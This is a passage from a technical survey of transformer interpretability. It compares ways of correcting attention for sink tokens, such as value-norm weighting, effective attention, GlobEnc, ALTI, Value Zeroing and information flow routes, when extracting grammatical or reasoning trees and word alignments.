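Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base, using 992 Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues released. Within a head, the standard deviation of $\|f(x)\|$ averaged 22% of the mean. In the head with the widest spread, $\|f(x)\|$ ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The input vectors varied only about half as much, so most of this variation comes from the transformation $f$.

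As in the earlier study, [CLS], [SEP], periods and commas had high attention weights. Their weighted lengths, however, were generally small. The rank correlation between $\alpha$ and $\|f(x)\|$, over all heads and layers, shows how far the two offset each other:

| Tokens | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Commas and periods | −0.25 |
| All others | −0.06 |

This is more direct evidence for no-op attention to [SEP] than the small gradients that Clark and colleagues measured. The correlation for commas and periods is much weaker. Many of them probably have a high weight and a vector of ordinary length, which is another reason to test punctuation marks one at a time.

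BERT also gives common words shorter vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent, the rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. Without special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

For tree extraction, this favors rare words as parents, whatever the sentence. It could raise the score under annotation schemes that make nouns and verbs the parents, and lower it under schemes that choose prepositions instead. The effect is usually modest, because with lengths between 0.78 and 1.22 times the mean, weighting can reverse a choice only if the two attention weights are within a factor of about 1.6. A useful control is to give every word the same attention weight, multiply by the lengths, and score the resulting tree.

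### A test on word alignment

The most direct test of how well the method recovers structure uses word alignment, which links each word of a translation to the source word it translates. Alignment is easier than recovering a tree, because each link can be picked separately and the links don't have to form a connected whole.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-English translation model with six layers and four heads per layer, five times from different random starting points. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. They compared the results with human annotations, using the alignment error rate:

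$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Here $A$ is the set of extracted links, $S$ the links annotators marked as certain, and $P$ the links they marked as certain or possible. Lower values are better.

They ran the test in two settings because early layers tend to attend to the source word for the English word the model has just read, while later layers tend to attend to the source word for the one it is about to produce. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the five models.

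| Setting | Layers | Attention weights | Weighted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word about to be produced | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| | Average of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| | Average of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The best-layer error also fell in models with eight heads per layer, from 49.3 to 43.4 and from 38.7 to 26.3. An error of 25.0 is between those of two standard statistical aligners, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0).

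The lengths of the weighted vectors were a poor guide to which layer to read. For the word just read, the layer with the longest vectors on average was also the most accurate, but for the word about to be produced, the layer with the longest vectors had an error of 83.0.

#### The end-of-sentence token

Much of the improvement probably comes from a single sink, the special token that ends the German sentence. This token tended to get high weights but had a short transformed vector. Kobayashi and colleagues counted a link to it as no alignment, so with raw weights, an English word that attends mostly to this token is left unaligned. With weighted vectors, the token drops in the ranking and a German word takes its place, just as S1 and S2 replace BOS when head A is corrected.

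Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, used the same data and the same type of model to classify the errors made with raw weights. In the best layer, wrong links to the end-of-sentence token or the final full stop made up 60.6% of errors for the word about to be produced and 38.7% for the word just read.

Excluding these tokens might have worked as well. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't test raw weights with the end-of-sentence token excluded, so their comparison doesn't separate the effect of weighting from that of filtering. In *Mask-Align* (2020), which presents a different alignment model, ignoring attention on sentence-final punctuation lowered the error of ordinary attention by 7.7 points. The gains from weighting were 6.3 and 4.8 points. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it gives no reason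 to think weighting works better than a well-chosen filter. Part of the gain from weighting may also come from summing vectors across heads, which reduces the influence of idle heads.

An advantage of weighting is that it doesn't require knowing in advance which token is the sink. In one of the five models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained, the final full stop, rather than the end-of-sentence token, had the near-zero value vector. A filter written for the end-of-sentence token would have missed this, but weighting would have discounted attention to the full stop automatically.

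They also suggest that the model attends to these tokens when it needs little from the German sentence. After writing "ladies and", for example, it can predict "gentlemen" largely from the English text so far. The German word that ranks highest after weighting may then be the right translation even though the model hardly used it. Its weighted length shows how little the model used it, unless researchers rescale the row afterwards.

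### How short the sink's vector must be

In head A of the worked example, suppose the items' transformed vectors have length 1. The table shows the weighted length for BOS at two lengths of its own vector, next to the weighted length of the correct parent:

| | BOS, vector length 0.1 | BOS, vector length 0.05 | Correct parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S2** | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.30 |
| **S3** | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.15 |
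| **S4** | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.06 |

A length of 0.1 corrects the edges for S2 and S3 but leaves S4 attached to BOS. A length of 0.05 corrects all three.

In general, let $\rho$ be the length of the sink's vector divided by that of the correct parent's vector. As before, $\lambda$ is the sink share and $r$ is the parent's fraction of the remaining attention. The parent outranks the sink when

$$\rho < \frac{r(1-\lambda)}{\lambda}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \lambda < \frac{r}{r+\rho}$$

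With $\rho = 1$, this condition is the one for unweighted attention. The limits on $\rho$ in head A are 0.43 for S2, 0.19 for S3 and 0.067 for S4. So the rows with the highest sink shares are the hardest to correct, although they are also the most likely to be idle.

Sinks in real models often fail this condition. Mudarisov and colleagues compared the size of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head, for five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio ranged from 0.05 to 0.30 across the models. S2 would get its correct parent anywhere in this range, but S3 would need a ratio in the lower part and S4 one close to the bottom. They measured the vectors before multiplying by $W_O$, which could change the ratios somewhat.

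They also recorded which token had the largest product of weight and value length in each row. The first token was still the most frequent winner in many heads:

| Model | Heads where the first token wins most often |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20–24% |
| Gemma 2B | 32–35% |
| Mistral 7B | 41% |
| Gemma 7B | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60–61% |

The ranges cover two text collections. A token could also rank first in its own row, but tree extraction doesn't allow a token to be its own parent. The first token would therefore outrank every possible parent in at least as many rows as these results imply, so value-norm weighting can't replace the rule that BOS is never a parent.

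The ratio can also change sharply between layers. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) measured it in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. In layer 1, BOS's value vector had a length of 0.73, while the median was 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. In layer 0, its length was 10.64 and the median for image tokens was 20.43, a ratio of 0.52. At that ratio, weighting would correct none of the edges in head A.

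On average, weighting still removes most of the sink's apparent importance. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the average weight on the first token in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.708 to 0.159. The attention on the other tokens stayed about as spread out, with an entropy of 2.58 instead of 2.61. Weighting may therefore do little to sharpen the choice between ordinary tokens, which determines the tree once BOS is excluded.

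#### When the sink is part of the tree

If the text has no BOS token and the sink falls on S1, then S2, S3 and S4 attend to S1 in head A with weights of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.92. S1 is the correct parent of S3, so a short value vector can also cause an error. If S1's vector has length 0.1, S4 stays wrongly attached to S1. If it has length 0.05, S4 moves to its correct parent, but S3 wrongly moves to S2. All three edges are correct only for lengths between about 0.053 and 0.065.

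Outside this range, the UUAS is 67%, the same as with raw weights and better than the 33% from deleting S1's column. Adding a token before the text is still the better solution if it moves the sink off S1.

### A sink with a fixed value

Weighting can't correct for a broadcast sink, because the sink's value vector has ordinary length. In head A, giving BOS a value vector of length 1 produces the star again, even though the sink only adds nearly the same vector to every token, as a bias would.

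This exposes a more general weakness. Because the weights in a row sum to 1, we can subtract any fixed vector $m$ from all the transformed values and add it back once:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) = m + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\big(f(x_j) - m\big)$$

The lengths depend partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point. A model that stored $m$ in the layer's output bias instead of in its value vectors would behave identically, but every length would be different. Kobayashi and colleagues leave out the output bias because it adds the same vector to every token. The value bias $b_V$ also adds a fixed vector to every update, but the lengths they compute include it.

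One test is to subtract a mean value vector and see whether the tree changes, but the outcome depends on which mean we subtract. The table shows the number of correct edges in head A, assuming the items' vectors have length 1 and all non-zero vectors are perpendicular.

| Vector subtracted from every value | Correct edges if BOS has length 0 | If BOS has length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Plain mean of the four value vectors | 0 | 0 |
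| The head's average update to S2, S3 and S4 | 1 | 1 |
| BOS's own vector | 3 | 3 |

Subtracting the plain mean of the value vectors doesn't correct the tree for the broadcast sink, and it makes the tree for the empty sink wrong by moving that sink's vector away from zero. The head's average update weights each value by the attention it receives, so it is closer to the sink's vector than the plain mean is, but still not close enough. Only subtracting BOS's vector works in both cases. That requires knowing which token is the sink, and in this example it gives the same tree as excluding BOS as a parent.

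For a delimiter or punctuation mark, it makes more sense to subtract that token's own average vector over many texts. This leaves the text-specific part of its vector, which is the part that could belong to a tree. A BOS token in a causal model has no text-specific part. The identity above also requires attention rows that sum to 1, so it doesn't hold for gpt-oss models, where the sink logit takes a share of the attention.

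### Vectors that cancel and short vectors that matter

Weighting attention by the length of the value vector ignores the vector's direction. Suppose a token gives attention weights of 0.30 to X, 0.30 to Y and 0.40 to Z. The value vectors of X and Y have length 2 and point in opposite directions, and Z's has length 0.5. The weighted lengths are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.20, so Z ranks last, even though X and Y cancel and the whole update comes from Z.

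Cunningham and Cirone include direction by measuring how much of each vector points the same way as the update:

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)\cdot u_i}{\|u_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|u_i\|}\,\cos\big(f(x_j), u_i\big)$$

These contribution weights sum to 1 over a row and can be negative. In the example they are 0, 0 and 1. They too can miss a large effect, since removing X alone would greatly change the update even though X's weight is 0.

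To compare the measures, they ranked the tokens of a text by each one and set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero. If a measure is good, zeroing its highest-ranked tokens should make the model's predictions much worse, and zeroing its lowest-ranked tokens should hardly matter. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on maths word problems and web text. Raw attention generally did worst, value-norm weighting did better, and contribution weights, which are computed from the whole layer's update, did best. Taking direction into account as well as size brought the largest single improvement. They left sink tokens out of the main comparison, so the benefit of weighting didn't come only from giving sinks less weight.

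In Llama 3.1 8B, weight times length explained 58% of the variance in the contribution weights of tokens after the first, while weight times cosine explained 83%. For these tokens, direction seems to matter more than length. Both figures measure agreement with the researchers' own measure, so they don't show whether either method recovers a correct tree.

A short vector can also matter to the model. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector tends to point slightly against those of the other tokens, with median cosines between about −0.1 and −0.2. Cunningham and Cirone found the same in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's predictions got steadily worse as they shrank the sink's value vector. They suggest that the sink cancels a shared direction that would otherwise build up from many small attention weights.

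Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that process video, audio and text together. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sink's value vectors were short but had a consistent structure. They rotated the head outputs of other tokens towards the sink's value without changing their lengths. This change in direction alone raised accuracy slightly, by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points on three sets of questions.

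Yoo and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Removing a head that gave the sink 0.755 of its attention improved overall performance by 1.36%, while removing one that gave it 0.776 reduced performance by 3.91%. They take this as evidence that the sink's value carries information. The heads' attention to other tokens could also explain the difference, as it does for heads A and B, so this result is weaker evidence than the rotation.

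This is another reason not to call a head idle just because its sink has a short value vector, but it doesn't make the sink a parent in the tree.

This weighting can also overstate a token's importance, because a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer uses and so have no effect on the answer. The formula $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$ does not account for this because it measures only the vector's contribution to the head's own output.

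### Current language models and reasoning trees

No published work appears to test value-norm weighting on reasoning trees, or on grammatical trees in current language models. Samuel and colleagues extracted trees from raw attention weights, and Hou and colleagues averaged raw weights over heads.

The closest recent work is *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), in which models read a random walk through a graph. The paper compares the shares of attention on the walk and on the instructions at the position where the model predicts its answer. The walk's share was higher with 16 solved examples in the prompt than with none, especially in the middle and later layers, for both raw weights and weighted vectors. This comparison is between two blocks of text, so it doesn't test whether either measure identifies the right links within the graph.

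Adapting MechanisticProbe would be straightforward. Instead of averaging the last token's attention over heads, we would compute

$$a^{(l)}_j = \Big\|\sum_h \alpha^{(l,h)}_{|T|,\,j}\; f^{(l,h)}(x_j)\Big\|$$

This weighting needs only one vector per token in each layer, because the probe uses a single row. Vector lengths can differ greatly between layers, so each layer would need its own scale. Otherwise the layers with the longest vectors would dominate the distances in the nearest-neighbour classifier.

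In the number-list task, the new measure would reduce the weight on the first number if GPT-2 gives it a short value vector. That could stop the classifier from treating all first numbers alike, but it could also make the classifier miss the first number when it is among the $k$ smallest. Only rerunning the experiment would show which effect is larger.

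## Measuring what reaches the output of a layer or of the whole model

Value-norm weighting measures each token's contribution to a single head's sum, or to the sum over a layer's heads. It doesn't show whether other tokens could have supplied the same output, or how large the contribution is compared with the layer's input vector. Several methods replace the attention weight with a fuller measure, and some of them discount sinks without identifying them first.

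### Effective attention

In a long text, a head's output doesn't determine its attention weights. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has more tokens than a value vector has coordinates, many rows of weights give exactly the same output. Trees extracted from those rows could differ even though the model would behave identically.

Different attention weights can produce the same output because of the left null space of the value matrix $V$, which has one value vector per row. This space contains every list of numbers, one per token, for which the value vectors sum to zero when each is multiplied by its token's number. Adding such a list to a row of attention weights leaves the output unchanged.

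For S4's row in head A of the worked example, suppose the items' value vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and BOS's value vector is 0.05 times S1's. Lowering BOS's weight by 0.20 and raising S1's by 0.01 leaves the head's output unchanged, because $0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$. The list $(-0.20,\ 0.01,\ 0,\ 0)$ is therefore in the null space.

Effective attention is what remains of a row $a_i$ after we subtract its projection onto the null space:

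$$a_i^{\perp} = a_i - \sum_{m=1}^{k} (a_i \cdot u_m)\,u_m$$

Here $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are perpendicular lists of length 1 that span the null space. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compute them with a singular value decomposition of $V$. The result for S4 depends on BOS's value vector:

| BOS's value vector | BOS | S1 | S2 (correct) | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
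| Zero | 0 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Length 0.05, same direction as S1's | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| Length 0.05, perpendicular to all the others | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 |

In the first row, BOS contributes nothing to the output, so effective attention deletes its column and S4 gets the right parent. In the middle row, BOS loses nearly all its weight, but S1 becomes the parent because the projection assigns to S1 what BOS contributed in the same direction. In the last row, there is no null space, so BOS keeps its full weight even though it contributes as little as in the middle row. Value-norm weighting makes S2 the parent in all three rows.

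The last case is the usual one in short texts. Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 coordinates, and Brunner and colleagues found that effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens. Most sentences are shorter than that, so using effective attention instead of raw attention rarely changes a grammatical tree. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) gives the exact dimension of the null space as the number of tokens minus the rank of the value matrix. Under a causal mask, each row needs its own projection, and early rows usually stay the same however long the text is.

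Effective weights can also be negative, and they need not sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the sign may carry useful information, but negative weights cause trouble for tree extraction because they have no logarithm and the symmetrized product turns two of them into a positive score. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection that keeps each row's sum at 1. This projection would leave head A's weights unchanged, because no other weights that sum to 1 give the same output.

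#### What it changes in BERT

Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base on five language-understanding tasks and used Kovaleva and colleagues' classifier to sort its attention maps by shape. The table gives the percentage of maps with vertical patterns, which are the columns that sinks produce, and the percentage with blocks.

| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
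|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |

The drop in vertical patterns is large in every task except SST-2, whose texts are short. The exact sizes are less certain, because the raw figures for RTE and QNLI match to the decimal in four of the classifier's five categories, which may be a copying error, and because the classifier was trained on raw attention tables, which contain no negative weights.

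Sun and Marasović interpret the increase in block patterns as evidence that effective attention reveals more linguistic structure, but BERT's segment embeddings may also explain it. BERT adds the same segment vector to every token of a sentence, which may make the tokens' value vectors similar, and the projection spreads weight over tokens with similar values. Also, a tree can't be recovered from a block unless something distinguishes the links within it.

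Effective attention greatly reduced the weight on [SEP] and punctuation but left the weight on [CLS] about the same. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that [CLS] generally contributed little too. Both results can be right, because a token with a short vector keeps its full weight if no combination of the other tokens' vectors can reproduce it, as BOS does in the last row of the example. The models also differed, since Sun and Marasović had fine-tuned theirs on specific tasks, while the earlier result came from BERT without fine-tuning.

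The extra computation roughly doubled the evaluation time, from 29 to 58 seconds on RTE and from about 11 to 21 minutes on QNLI.

### Counting the residual connection and normalization

Effective attention stops at the head. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended their vector lengths to the whole attention block. In BERT, the block adds the heads' updates to the token's own vector $x_i$ and then normalizes the sum. They show that the result splits exactly into one vector per token:

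$$\tilde x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g_i\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ij} f^{(h)}(x_j)\Big) + g_i\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{(h)}_{ii} f^{(h)}(x_i) + x_i\Big) + \beta$$

$$g_i(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s_i} \odot \gamma$$

Here $m(z)$ is the mean of the coordinates of $z$, $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the coordinates of the whole sum, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. The split is exact because every part of the sum is divided by the same $s_i$.

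The first term is what the token gets from its context, and the next is what it keeps of itself. The mixing ratio is the length of the context part divided by the sum of both lengths. Its average depends greatly on what the measure includes:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and an equal residual share | 48.6% | 47.9% |
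| Weighted vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Weighted vectors, residual and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

By the most complete measure, about 81% of a BERT token's output from each attention block comes from the token itself, mostly through the residual connection. Attention rollout assumes about half. The share that comes from other tokens varies from 1.3% to 61.3% between tokens and layers, and it is higher in smaller models, at 37% in BERT-tiny compared with 15% in BERT-large.

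*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) argues that the ratio understates mixing because the residual vector already contains context from earlier layers. The objection is fair for the model as a whole, but not for a single layer. Combining layers requires measuring how much each one adds.

#### The effect on a tree

Within one layer, the residual connection has little effect on the extracted tree because it changes only a token's link to itself, which tree extraction ignores. Normalization can change the ranking of the token's links to other tokens, but only through $\gamma$ and the subtraction of means.

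The difference is much larger across layers, because an idle row now mostly copies its own token forward instead of copying BOS. Suppose a model has twelve identical layers, each containing only head A. The items' values and the residual vectors have length 1, BOS's value has length 0.05, and we divide each row of lengths by its sum. After twelve layers, BOS's share of S4's row is 0.38, compared with more than 0.99 under rollout with equal mixing.

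The product still gives the wrong parent. S1 gets 0.31 of the row, while S2, the correct parent, gets 0.08, because S1's share also includes influence that passes through S2 and S3. Multiplying layers measures influence from all ancestors, so a parent is easier to find in the single-layer tables.

### Combining layers: GlobEnc and ALTI

In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) replaced the attention tables in rollout with tables of vector lengths and added parts of the layer step by step. For fine-tuned BERT-base models, they compared each version's ranking of input tokens with a ranking based on gradients. The table shows the average rank correlation for classifying sentiment (SST-2) and for judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

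| Version | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| with an equal residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| with a measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| with an equal residual share | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| with the residual and first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| with the residual and both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

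Vector lengths and the actual residual account for most of the improvement. Including only the first normalization ruins it, apparently because a few extreme learned weights in BERT's two normalizations point in opposite directions and partly cancel. A more complete measure can thus be worse than a simpler one if it includes one step but omits a later step that offsets it. GlobEnc leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, which isn't linear and so can't be split into one vector per token.

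Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argue that length is the wrong quantity. Their method, ALTI, scores how close each token's vector $z_{ij}$ lies to the block's output $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - z_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - z_{ik}\|_1\big)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, so a few very large coordinates dominate it less than they dominate Euclidean length. ALTI then multiplies the tables of successive layers.

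In the earlier example where X and Y cancel and the whole update comes from Z, value-norm weighting ranks Z last. If X and Y lie along one coordinate axis and Z along another, ALTI gives Z a score of 1 and gives X and Y scores of 0.

Ferrando and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. For BERT on SST-2, the average drop was 0.317 with ALTI, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.074 with rollout. On subject-verb agreement, the drops were 0.372, 0.251 and 0.108. GlobEnc's close agreement with gradients therefore doesn't show that it finds the tokens the model depends on. Neither test involves a tree, since both rank input tokens by their effect on one answer.

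### Removing one value and rerunning the layer

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces Value Zeroing, which accounts for the feed-forward network by intervening on the layer instead of splitting vectors. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in every head of a layer, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and recomputes the layer. The score for the link from $i$ to $j$ is the cosine distance between token $i$'s old and new outputs.

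An empty sink therefore scores close to zero and a broadcast sink scores high, although neither is a parent in the tree. Computing these scores requires rerunning each layer once for every token in the text.

The paper tested the method on sentences with one known link. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the form of the verb "do" depends on "pictures". BERT receives the sentence with the verb masked, and a good measure should give "pictures" a high score in the masked token's row. Raw attention did worse than random scores in every layer. Vector lengths did much better, and Value Zeroing did best.

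The version of vector lengths that includes the residual and first normalization seemed to miss the important words, partly because of the scoring. The residual gives the masked token a large share of its own row, which leaves less for every other word. A tree extraction that ignores links from a token to itself would avoid that part of the penalty.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also combined the scores across layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each input word. For BERT without fine-tuning, the rank correlation was 0.26 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for vector lengths, 0.17 for ALTI and −0.10 for raw attention. Value Zeroing again did best, but even its combined scores only weakly indicate how much each word affects the model's output.

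### Information flow routes

The measures so far give one table per layer or one for the whole model. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) builds a graph instead. Each node is a token's vector at one point in the model, and each edge is an attention link, a feed-forward network or a residual connection. The method starts from the vector used to predict the next token and works backwards, keeping only edges whose score is above a threshold $\tau$.

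Ferrando and Voita use ALTI's closeness measure as the score and compute it separately for each head. They fold normalization into the transformed value vector because it comes before attention in GPT-2 and Llama. Within each head, they remove weak links and rescale the rest before adding up the heads.

This order can solve the problem of idle heads, but the result depends on $\tau$. In the earlier example, one head links S4 to its correct parent, S2, and eleven idle heads lean slightly towards S3. Suppose the items' values and the residual have length 1, BOS's value has length 0.05, and every contribution lies along its own coordinate axis. Each score is then the vector's share of the total length:

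| Link from S4 | Score in the active head | Score in each idle head | Total, $\tau = 0.04$ | Total, $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.14 |
| S1 | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| S2 (correct) | 0.171 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| S3 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.28 |

The totals are shown before rescaling, which doesn't change their order. Ferrando and Voita used a threshold of 0.04 for a GPT-2 graph and 0.01 for Llama 2. In this example, the lower threshold restores both the sink and the wrong parent.

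Pruning therefore removes edges to the first token when its value vector is short enough, without a special rule for BOS. Some edges to BOS may remain, but Ferrando and Voita don't count them. Edges to a broadcast sink would usually remain, because its vector makes up a large part of the output.

In Llama 2 7B, the first period in a text behaves like BOS. It receives almost nothing from attention or the feed-forward networks except in the first and last few layers, so its part of the graph is a nearly unbroken line of residual connections. Later tokens divide their attention between this period and BOS. This happens even when the period belongs to an abbreviation such as "St." and doesn't end a sentence.

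#### Comparison with known circuits

Earlier researchers had used patching to identify the GPT-2 heads that handle two tasks: naming the person who receives something in a sentence about two people, and completing a date range with a later year. Patching replaces part of the model's computation with values from another prompt and measures the effect. The information flow routes largely contained the same heads. The routes also contained several general-purpose heads, which disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for a contrasting prompt.

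The known structure in this test is a set of heads, not a tree of tokens, so a method could find the right heads and still link the wrong tokens. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to compare how models process different languages, notes that information flow routes tend to yield larger circuits with more generic components. But they are faster to compute. Ferrando and Voita needed 5 seconds for 50 examples of the first task, while an automated patching method took 8 minutes.

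### Newer attribution graphs

Dai and colleagues traced graphs that also include what happens inside the feed-forward networks. For each layer, they train a transcoder, which imitates the feed-forward network using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are the nodes of the graph. For a written solution, the method traces each generated token back to earlier ones and merges the results into one graph.

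An empty sink should get little weight in such a graph because the edges reflect contributions rather than attention. But hubs such as spaces and periods remain.

Dai and colleagues also trained a five-layer model to find the shortest path between two nodes of a graph, with 98% accuracy. In the case they illustrate, the third layer merges the tokens for two connected nodes, and the model then predicts the second node as the next step. Because the correct path is known in this task, they could have properly scored structure recovery, but they give only the illustration. With real language models, tracing one solution took between half an hour and three hours on an H200 GPU. They warn that the traced graphs can have missing or spurious edges.

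### How the measures compare

None of these studies scored its measure against a complete grammatical or reasoning tree. The table lists the closest test for each one.

| Measure | What it includes | What it misses | Cost | Test against a known structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective attention | The part of a row that affects the head's output | Short but distinct sink vectors, and everything after the head | About twice the evaluation time | None |
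| GlobEnc | Vector lengths, residual and both normalizations | Direction, and the direct effect of the feed-forward network | About 5 seconds for 256 short texts, including simpler versions | None, only gradients |
| ALTI | Closeness to the attention block's output, including the residual | Feed-forward network and final classifier | One run of the model, plus distances for every pair of tokens | None, only deletion of input tokens |
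| Value Zeroing | The whole layer | Information that several tokens share | One rerun of each layer per token | One known link per sentence |
| Information flow routes | Attention by head, residual and feed-forward networks | Steps inside the feed-forward network | 5 seconds for 50 short prompts | Known heads for two GPT-2 tasks |
| Attribution graphs (Dai and colleagues) | Features inside the feed-forward networks | Edges that the tracing fails to find | 0.5 to 3 hours per solution | An unscored illustration of path finding |

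## Testing whether the corrected tree is the one the model uses

A correction can be wrong and still improve the match with the annotated tree. In head A, subtracting different reference vectors from the values gave between zero and three edges that matched it. A researcher who tries several corrections and keeps the best will therefore often see an improvement, even where attention contains no tree. The annotated tree may also differ from the steps the model took. If a model combines the two rules about cold and rough people before it uses the fact about Erin, a correction that brings the extracted tree closer to the annotation makes it a less accurate description of what the model did.

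Controls can show whether something simpler than a tree would produce the same score, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the edges.

### A randomly initialized model

Hou and colleagues rescale each MechanisticProbe score against the same classifier's score on a randomly initialized model. This guards against a probe that learns the task from its labels, but it can't correct for a sink unless the random model has one too.

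Studies of training indicate that it doesn't. In the small Llama-style models that Gu and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, first-token sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined saved checkpoints of Pythia 1B and counted the heads whose strongest pattern was attention to the first token. None of the 128 heads qualified at steps 1 or 512, but 14 did at step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, and 74 did at the end. Kim and colleagues saw a similar rise in the middle and later layers of a smaller Pythia-style model.

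Position has some effect even in a random model. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) derives that, before training, the first token's vector varies more than later ones, because attention averages each later token with its predecessors. The paper suggests that this difference leads training to settle on the first token as the sink. But the difference doesn't amount to a sink, and Hou and colleagues' random GPT-2 contributed almost nothing to their baseline. Its $F_1$ for choosing the useful numbers was between 0.47 and 0.50, and guessing in the right proportions would give about 0.50.

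The pretrained GPT-2 is a better control for sinks, because it normally has a strong first-token sink but solved none of the number problems. Hou and colleagues report its scores, so we can put them into the formula for $S_{P1}$ in place of the random model's:

| $k$ | $S_{P1}$ against the random model | $S_{P1}$ against pretrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 93% |
| 5 | 88% | 84% |
| 7 | 77% | 68% |
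| 8 | 79% | 73% |

The scores stay high, so an ordinary GPT-2 sink can't account for most of them. But fine-tuning may have changed the sink, and the pretrained model's attention already slightly reflects the size of the numbers, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the sink alone.

Another test is to compare trees from partly trained checkpoints. In OLMo 1B, Xu found induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, after 23 billion tokens of training. The share of first-token heads was still only 7% at 117 billion tokens, but 70% at 264 billion. Extracting trees from the two later checkpoints would show how much the trees change as the sink forms, although the model also learns other things in between.

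A random model is still worth including because probes that beat guessing may do no better than probes on an untrained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment with sentiment probes on BERT. The probes beat guessing in every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of the model.

### A sink-matched shuffle

A more direct control for the sink would keep each row's sink share and randomly permute the weights on the other items. This is a proposal, not an established test. In the notation used earlier, the shuffled weight is

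$$\alpha^{\text{shuf}}_{ij} = (1-\lambda_i)\, r_{i,\pi_i(j)}$$

where $\pi_i$ is a random reordering of the items that row $i$ can attend to. The researcher then repeats the whole extraction on the shuffled table. Any score that survives comes from the sink shares, the causal mask and the extraction rule, because the shuffle has destroyed the preferences among items.

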